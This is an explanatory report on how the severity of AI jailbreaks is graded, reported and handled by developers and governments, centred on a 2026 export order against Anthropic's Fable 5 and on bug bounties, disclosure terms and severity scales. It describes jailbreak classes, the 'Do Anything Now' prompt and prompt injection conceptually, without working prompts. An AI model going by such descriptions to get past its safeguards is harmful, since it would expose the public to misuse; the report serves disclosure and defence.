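# How the severity of AI jailbreaks is judged, disclosed and acted on by governments

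## What is a jailbreak, and why does its severity have to be judged?

On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government acted because officials had learned of a method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic cut off both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* dismissed the method as narrow and the software flaws found with it as minor.

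AI developers call such a method a jailbreak. It is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked, and some writers call it a bypass. Two weeks after the order, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, still described the severity of the finding as contested. By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a bypass. The dispute was over how much the bypass mattered, and Anthropic pointed out that the AI industry had no agreed way to measure that.

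### The safeguards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. That text includes a lot of chemistry, biology and computer security, so a capable model can help with dangerous work unless its developer takes steps to prevent this. Anthropic lists four kinds of protection for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

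Safety training, or refusal training, changes the model itself. The developer trains the model further on requests it should decline, and afterwards it usually refuses a plain question about how to build a bomb. The model may well still have the dangerous knowledge, but the training makes it less likely to use it.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request or answer, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Some of the blocked requests are harmless because the company sets its classifiers to err on the side of blocking.

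Much computer security work is dual use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. A request to probe a company's network for weak points may come from a thief or from a tester the company hired, in exactly the same words, so reading the text can't settle which it is. Access controls deal with this problem by restricting who can use a model. Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted partners.

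Monitoring is used to detect attacks after they have happened. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests, each of which might look harmless on its own. Developers can then ban the users responsible and strengthen the classifiers.

Security engineers call this stacking of imperfect protections defence in depth. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compare it in *AI Security Leaderboard* to building an aeroplane that can land after losing an engine. But the gain is easy to overstate. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred only if their failures were unrelated, and an attacker who knows about both layers will look for prompts that get past both.

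There is still some evidence that layers of safeguards help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the earlier system, while the later one took more than seven hours of expert effort and a newly invented method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute often found systems much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. It also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend mostly on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards.

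Much of that work is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the model's tendency to refuse and run it without classifiers.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" alone conveys little, because it can refer to something harmless. For example, chatbots usually run under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic describes techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a type of jailbreak, but it doesn't try to prevent them because it publishes the system prompts itself.

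A universal jailbreak, at the other extreme, is one method that unblocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. The best-known early example is "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that circulated in ChatGPT's early days. According to CNAS, users could add it to almost any question, including ones about hacking, chemical weapons or prohibited sexual content, and get an answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards, the speaker likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. Consistency matters because a serious attack takes many steps, and someone who gets stuck after one forbidden answer has gained much less than someone who can keep asking.

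A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Anthropic put the June finding in this class.

The line between universal and limited jailbreaks is not firm. Timm and colleagues, who work with the safety non-profit FAR.AI, count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of their test requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological or cyber threats. A method that works only for hacking can therefore qualify, although its reach is far narrower than that of "Do Anything Now". UK AISI also looks at the quality of the answers, and the universal jailbreaks it reports drew out answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Breadth alone does not determine how dangerous a jailbreak is, because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a limited jailbreak aimed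 at a high-risk subject can still do harm.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A developer cannot simply fix a jailbreak the way a programmer can fix SQL injection, a well-known software flaw. A website with this flaw inserts visitors' text directly into its database commands, so a visitor who types a command can make the database carry it out. The programmer fixes the flaw by rewriting the faulty line using parameterisation, a way of writing queries that prevents the database from ever treating the visitor's text as a command.

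A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking, a stranger hides instructions in a document that a model will read. He explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some passages over others, but this only makes the model more likely to do so. Refusals are also tendencies learned in training, and no single rule in the model produces them.

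Practitioners differ on how much this matters. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from a newsletter for security professionals, treats jailbreaks as another problem, like SQL injection, that the industry can learn to reduce even if it can't always eliminate it. Willison (2025) disagrees, arguing that a correctly parameterised query gives complete protection against SQL injection, that a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it and restore that protection, and that nothing relying on SQL databases would be safe if the defence worked only 99% of the time. The two views are partly compatible. New software keeps introducing new vulnerabilities, but developers can fix each one permanently, and it is doubtful that they can do the same for jailbreaks.

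After the June report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. But a fix like this only improves a filter, and it is hard to know which attacks still get through. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) calls such repairs "bandaids" that target one attack mechanism while many similar ones may remain. Timm and colleagues had the same expectation when they built their tests. They assumed that companies would already have blocked the exact prompts in public circulation, so they adapted the ideas behind them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, noting that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

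Whether a jailbreak works also depends on chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question asked twice gets two different answers, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains. A jailbreak may fail four times and work on the fifth. Many software bugs can be reproduced at will, but a jailbreak has a success rate, which can't be worked out from a single screenshot of a forbidden answer. A single refusal after a fix is equally weak evidence that the fix has worked.

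The most fundamental difference is that the safeguards, both refusal training and classifiers, learn the line between allowed and forbidden from examples. CNAS describes the result as an approximate boundary: better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly to requests unlike those it has seen, so some dangerous requests will fall on the permitted side.

Two mathematical results support this. Quanta Magazine reports that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues studied filters that sit outside a model. Such a filter has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, or it would be too slow and costly to run. The group showed that any safeguard with fewer computing resources than the model will have gaps. The result doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but running one on every request would be expensive.

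The other result comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who adapted the reasoning Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that a finite set of axioms cannot capture all of mathematics. According to NIST's summary, Vassilev concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Adding a rule against the latest attack only produces a longer finite set, to which the proof still applies. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists but not how to find it, so Vassilev advises continuing to search for weaknesses and update defences, limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, and trying to make the search require more resources than attackers have.

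Anthropic takes much the same position. At Fable 5's launch, it thought completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible, and on the day of the government's order it wrote that perfect resistance was probably not possible today "for any model provider". Anthropic had an obvious reason to say this, since it was defending its product. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and NIST had announced Vassilev's proof three days before the order. The position also fits UK AISI's testing, which by December 2025 had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it examined.

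### Asking how bad it is

Models still differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried random combinations of known techniques on several leading models. They put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not test the more expensive attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so finding no jailbreak in one set of tests doesn't mean a different search will find none.

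Knowing whether a model can be jailbroken is not very informative, because with enough effort the answer is nearly always yes. That answer also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that recites instructions already on its developer's website from one that would guide a stranger through an attack on a power grid. Developers need to know how severe each jailbreak is to decide which reports to deal with first. Officials need to know this to choose a response, and the options in CNAS's list range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

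Security researchers have dealt with an endless supply of software flaws for decades, and people who work on jailbreaks are now trying to adopt their methods for scoring and reporting flaws.

The usual scale for scoring flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by a US non-profit called FIRST. An assessor rates a flaw on a fixed set of characteristics, which produces a score from 0 to 10. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the bands for the current version: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. The database's staff score only the innate features of a flaw, and if a vendor publishes no details, they assume the worst and enter a 10. NVD also warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A flaw can score highly even if nobody exploits it or no outsider can reach the affected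 machine. On 10 June 2026, two days before the Fable 5 order, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* lists the criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate its use, and what damage would follow. Resilient Cyber interprets the directive to mean that CVSS scores no longer drive federal patching. Anthropic cited CVSS as a precedent before drafting its own Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), although CVSS users had already learned not to rely on it alone.

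Security researchers usually report software flaws through coordinated disclosure. They tell the owner privately, wait for a limited period, typically a few months, while the owner prepares a fix, and then publish. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has acted as a go-between. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies and then issues public advisories, so that no single vendor can bury a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks. This process is less suited to jailbreaks because it relies on a fix making publication safe, and close variants of a fixed jailbreak may still work, sometimes on another company's model. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or the waiting period has run out, but the full prompts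 and harmful answers would stay confidential.

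## How do developers tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one?

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back at the end of June 2026, it described three classes of jailbreak, based on the kind of help they unblock: minor, narrow harmful and universal. To classify a jailbreak, an assessor would check whether the answers it produced were harmful or were of a kind the classifiers block only as a precaution. A jailbreak is minor if it gets past only the precautionary blocks. One that unblocks harmful behaviour is narrow harmful if it unblocks a single specific behaviour, and universal if it unblocks an entire class of them.

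Anthropic considers most narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity and is most concerned about universal ones. It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. As of 30 June, it considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal ones.

This ranking has exceptions. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July, allows assessors to raise a rating when a single output is dangerous enough by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, which could justify a higher rating even if the jailbreak that revealed it was narrow or unreliable.

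### The safety margin

The minor class exists because Anthropic deliberately blocks more than it thinks is dangerous. Its classifiers make mistakes in both directions, so if it blocked only what it believed was harmful, harmful requests that looked slightly milder than they were would get through. To leave a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. As a result, the model refuses reasonable requests from people whose work falls within that margin.

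The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A disguised prompt may get past the classifier but get answers only to requests within the margin, where an answer is very unlikely to do harm.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. Anthropic says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so a harmful request that slipped through could do more damage. The company knew the extra false alarms would frustrate users but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

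A larger margin means that more bypasses count as minor jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic considers it low-risk to ask a model which services are running on a publicly accessible computer system. If one model's classifier allows that request but the next model's blocks it, a prompt that gets the same answer anyway counts as a jailbreak. The number of reported jailbreaks can therefore rise, along with the share that are minor, without the model becoming more dangerous. The model may even be safer, since an attacker has to get past more blocked requests before reaching anything harmful. This makes a simple count of jailbreaks a poor way to compare two models.

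The same mechanism gives the developer a lot of influence over the severity label. Anthropic decides which of the requests it blocks are probably harmless, and if it misjudges one, it will wrongly rate a jailbreak that gets that request past the block as minor.

The margin can also shrink. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company later adjusted the model's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A prompt that bypassed the classifier to get one of the newly allowed requests answered once counted as a minor jailbreak, but it would no longer count as one.

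Anthropic's descriptions of a minor jailbreak don't quite match. A diagram caption places such a jailbreak inside the safety margin. The main text says it may sometimes go further, into "ambiguously harmful behavior", as long as it stops short of the core harmful behaviours. One of Anthropic's examples of an ambiguous request is finding security vulnerabilities, which is what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. A bypass that reached an ambiguous request could still count as minor under the main text's definition, but would be too serious under the caption's.

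### Four categories of cyber use

In July, Anthropic explained in more detail which cybersecurity requests it considers harmful. It trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Two of Anthropic's examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission); writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
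| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Anthropic prohibits an activity if the activity is overtly criminal, could do very serious harm or has relatively little direct defensive benefit. In each case attackers stand to gain far more than defenders. Some prohibited activities still have defensive uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software.

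High-risk dual-use requests are harder to judge because security professionals make them every day, and the text of a request doesn't show who is asking. Anthropic therefore aims to block them for all Fable 5 users, including those with permission.

The cyber classifiers do not cover some activities that people might associate with hacking, such as online fraud without malware, cheating in games and automated solving of captchas. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

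The four categories correspond only roughly to the three classes of jailbreak. Low-risk dual use overlaps considerably with the safety margin, so a bypass that reaches nothing worse should be minor. A bypass that gets the model to write ransomware is at least a narrow harmful jailbreak. A bypass that unblocks a high-risk dual-use task, such as a penetration test, is harder to classify, because Anthropic means to block the task but the person asking may have a good reason. If the request counts as ambiguous, the bypass could be minor under the broader definition.

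### Vulnerabilities that other models can find

Anthropic classes finding a vulnerability as high-risk dual use if other widely available models cannot easily find the same one, and as low-risk dual use if other models or tools already can. Defenders have to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them, and Anthropic argues that if many models can find a particular vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. Anthropic also cites the security community's long-standing view that publishing vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

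Anthropic is stricter about exploits. Attackers can sometimes build one from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw, so the company blocks automatic exploit generation. It also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top experts can identify.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities is sensible but awkward to apply. Two users can ask the model in the same words to look for flaws in different pieces of code, and one request may turn up a flaw any model would notice while the other turns up something new. The classifier has to assess each request before the result is known. Settling the matter afterwards requires testing other models on the same code, and Anthropic doesn't list which models count as widely available.

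The answer also changes over time. If only one model can find a vulnerability in June, several may be able to find it by December, and finding it then counts as low-risk instead of high-risk. This makes sense if severity means how much a particular jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. But if all the leading models improve together, each developer can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little, even though attackers as a group can do much more than before.

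OpenAI relies more on who is asking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue, an access tier for defensive work whose members can use GPT-5.6 Sol for authorised tasks such as vulnerability discovery and malware analysis. A second tier, Daybreak Red, covers offensive tasks and more advanced defensive ones. A member of Daybreak Blue who gets a list of flaws in an employer's code is using the service as OpenAI intended, but the same list can be evidence of a jailbreak if another user gets it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it gives vetted partners Mythos 5.

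### What other developers treat as severe

Many developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do if a model has them. Developers use these frameworks to rate models rather than jailbreaks, but the frameworks are a reasonable guide to which jailbreaks a company would take seriously, because a jailbreak gives users access to abilities that the safeguards were meant to block.

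METR, an independent evaluation group, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all tracked threats from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI also tracked threats from radiological and nuclear weapons.

Developers drew the lines within those subjects differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry was meaningful help that would let a novice create a known threat, and its "Critical" threshold included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Microsoft had four levels. A model was at the low level if it did not respond to questions about developing such weapons or gave only public information, and at the medium level if it gave an expert some help with a known threat. It reached the critical level if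 it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person or gave an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had identified. Unlike most of the others, xAI heavily emphasized numerical benchmarks.

The thresholds also use different baselines. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compared the help a model gives with what someone could do using the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline was a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous no matter how many rival models acquire it. Anthropic's rule for vulnerabilities has a moving baseline, since it compares Fable 5 with whatever else is available now. A fixed baseline is better for measuring how much danger AI has added overall, while a moving one is better for deciding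 whether fixing a particular weakness would make much difference.

Several of these companies have updated their frameworks since METR's comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the newer versions are fuller but sometimes still lack numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. A company can therefore call a risk severe without first deciding what result would show that a model had reached that level, or who would make that judgment.

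### Which jailbreaks earn a reward

Bug bounties are more concrete than frameworks because a company has to say what it will pay for, but they are also much narrower. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The large advertised rewards for jailbreaks, however, are mostly for biological and other weapons-related subjects.

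Since July 2026, OpenAI has offered $50,000, twice the previous reward, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller sums for partial wins. Researchers must apply to join the private programme.

In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single prompt got the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. The pass mark is strict, since a prompt that cleared four of the five questions could earn only a discretionary award, even though 80% is above the 75% success rate at which Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal. But the test is lenient in scope, because five questions on one subject cover much less ground than the word "universal" suggests.

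OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a larger reward for a broader jailbreak. The first person to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt would receive $25,000, while the first team to do it with several prompts would receive $10,000. The single prompt presumably earned more because an attacker could keep reusing it.

OpenAI's separate, public Safety Bug Bounty generally excludes jailbreaks. For example, it does not pay for those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could easily find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts some prompt injection attacks if they work at least half the time, such as hidden text that makes another user's AI agent leak private data. OpenAI may also make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if it can take specific steps to fix them.

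This last condition dates back at least to OpenAI's original bounty, which excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. The condition is reasonable for a bounty, since a company wants to pay for reports it can act on, but it is a bad way to judge severity, because a jailbreak is worse if the developer can't fix it soon. Under Anthropic's draft scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise the rating.

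Anthropic has a similar split between programmes. It excludes jailbreaks from its bounty for flaws in infrastructure and code, and asks researchers to email them to a separate address. It also runs a continuing bounty for jailbreaks, open to researchers it accepts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably "regardless of the input prompt". Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounty as a programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since the June dispute, Anthropic has also let anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it doesn't pay for them.

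According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude all jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which cover conventional security problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which resembles OpenAI's original argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and think some fixes are much quicker.

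Apart from OpenAI's partial awards and case-by-case exceptions, researchers who want to be paid have little reason to look for anything except a universal jailbreak in a weapons-related subject. Developers may still consider other jailbreaks serious. Anthropic set up its unpaid cyber programme because it wanted those reports too, and OpenAI's framework includes cybersecurity among the severe risks. The size of a reward is also weak evidence of severity, because companies also set prices according to how much work a finding takes and who else might buy it. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to that amount for exceptional critical findings in its security bounty. This is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fears a break-in to its systems three times as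 much as a biological attack.

### Novelty

Bounties reward novelty as well as danger. In OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, only the first true universal jailbreak could win the top prize. A researcher who submitted the same prompt a week later would have found something equally dangerous but told the company nothing new. Anthropic's earlier *Model safety bug bounty* also required novelty, offering up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" on safeguards that it had not yet released.

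An exact duplicate is easy to recognise, but a variant is harder, because people can reword a prompt endlessly without changing the idea behind it. One practical test is whether the existing fix stops the variant. The developer learns little if a classifier trained on the first report also blocks the second, but if the second gets through, the fix was too narrow, even though the idea is old. Researchers often can't tell how a company would treat a variant, because developers grade submissions themselves and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain, often keep the criteria private.

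OpenAI tied each of its earlier rounds to a named model, so a technique already known from older models could presumably still win if it was the first to clear all the questions on the new one. That helps OpenAI learn whether its latest safeguards stop familiar attacks, as well as whether someone can invent a new one.

A familiar jailbreak can still be serious. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without modification. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every field tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A bounty that requires novelty would pay nothing for this jailbreak, but it exposed a serious failure of the safeguards because anyone with access to the model could have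 copied it.

A jailbreak can be more severe because it is well known. One of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft scale is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets the maximum score on this criterion, while a new method that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero. Novelty can also make a jailbreak more severe, since a developer may have no defence ready for an attack it has never seen.

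Developers have to judge novelty and severity separately. 0DIN, a group that analyses jailbreak tactics, wanted its scoring system to look at more than novelty, and it rates methods on severity, flexibility and real-world impact (*Quantifying the Unruly*). The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed an industry scale. Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (*New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

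## What happens to a jailbreak report after it is filed?

Someone who finds a jailbreak must first work out where to report it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could name only two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with a dedicated route for reporting jailbreaks. These routes cover only some subjects, and their terms vary a lot.

### Where a report can go

Anthropic opened the most accessible reporting route in July 2026, when Fable 5 came back on the market. Anyone can use it to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who report a jailbreak don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report it to other developers whose models it affects.

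Both companies handle jailbreaks related to biological weapons through paid programmes with much stricter terms. Successful applicants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic then gives them free access to a version of its latest model protected by the same classifiers as the public one, along with the harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer.

| Programme | Who can report | Top reward | What the finder may disclose |
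|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they are in it, unless Anthropic consents to more |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Varies by round | No prompts, answers, findings or communications |

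Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who is turned down, or who won't sign, has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. This seems too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Its software bounty policy from May also gives an email address for reporting any jailbreak. But neither the form nor the email address comes with terms on how Anthropic will grade a jailbreak or when the finder can publish it.

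The other large developers offer less. Google prefers to rely on the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Google did not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns on the legal form that it may not act. Neither tool has a place to describe the method used to get the answer. SpaceXAI takes reports of model problems by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. This is one person's experience from over a year ago, but the report was among the most serious a developer could receive.

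Many researchers don't know about the reporting channels that exist. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Short forms encourage people to report, but they can omit what the recipient needs to reproduce the problem. Developers said they need to know the exact version of the model and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for everything else.

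### From triage to a fix

The developer's own staff normally decide how serious a report is. In its biology programme, Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that draw more detailed and accurate answers from the model, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". But it has published its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so outsiders can read those criteria.

Being well known in the field gives a finder little more control over what happens to a report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper report that the companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

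After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained, tested and announced a new classifier within 18 days of the government's order. The case was unusual because two flagship models were offline and government staff helped test the fix, so it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary report takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers' average times to fix jailbreaks made public, which would be a better guide.

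Since June, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise sets no deadline for less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic decides which ones are severe. For its software bounty, however, Anthropic promises to acknowledge every submission within three business days.

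### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak quiet. If a finder posts it on social media, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that this is dangerous. Software flaws carry a similar risk. In October 2026, news of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP leaked out of a coordinated disclosure, and Willison (2026) reported that attack code was circulating the night before the fixes came out. A jailbreak can stay risky for longer than a software flaw, since a variant may still work after the developer has blocked the original.

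This is a strong argument for an embargo, but the agreements go further. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme can't disclose even a fixed jailbreak without the company's consent. As a result, the public knows little about how many universal jailbreaks these programmes find. Anthropic is much more open in its software bounty. It supports researchers' right to publish, though it asks them to coordinate the timing, and it promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

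The difference may exist partly because a software flaw is much less useful to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, whereas instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. This is a reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't say that a jailbreak existed and has been fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the strength of outside pressure explains why Anthropic's cyber channel is much more open than its biology programme. After the June order, the company badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports their explanation, as Anthropic announced the channel and the end of the export controls in the same post.

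The proposed agreements would keep only full prompts and harmful answers from the public, and would let finders alert governments and other affected developers. It is unclear whether someone who has signed an existing agreement can warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members share this information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

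Strict terms can also deter finders. When OpenAI advertised its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. One said the subject was in their area of interest but called the agreement "a lot to ask". Many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

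### Legal protection

Looking for jailbreaks can violate a developer's rules, because usage policies generally prohibit attempts to get harmful answers. The developer can respond by closing the researcher's account or taking legal action. Companies that invite outsiders to test their software usually offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who research in good faith and follow agreed rules.

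Anthropic makes this promise in its software bounty policy, but reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so someone who reports one to the email address it provides can't be sure that the promise applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same gap across the industry. A company may be unlikely to sue someone who privately reports a jailbreak, but losing an account is enough to end a researcher's work on a model.

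No company can promise immunity from criminal law. This matters most when a jailbreak can make an image or video model produce child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence is a crime in many places. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this legal risk. They call safe harbour for good-faith researchers essential, but acknowledge that a better reporting system won't settle who is liable for what.

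### Sending one report to everyone affected

Researchers proposed a common process for disclosing AI flaws well before the Fable 5 dispute. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) contrasted the ad hoc reporting of AI harms with the established process for software vulnerabilities, and proposed adapting that process to machine learning. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) still described vendors as differing widely in whether they acknowledged AI-specific vulnerabilities.

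Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after their survey to try to provide the missing reporting system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Finders must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format, suggests who should receive it, and sends it to the recipients the finder selects. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves.

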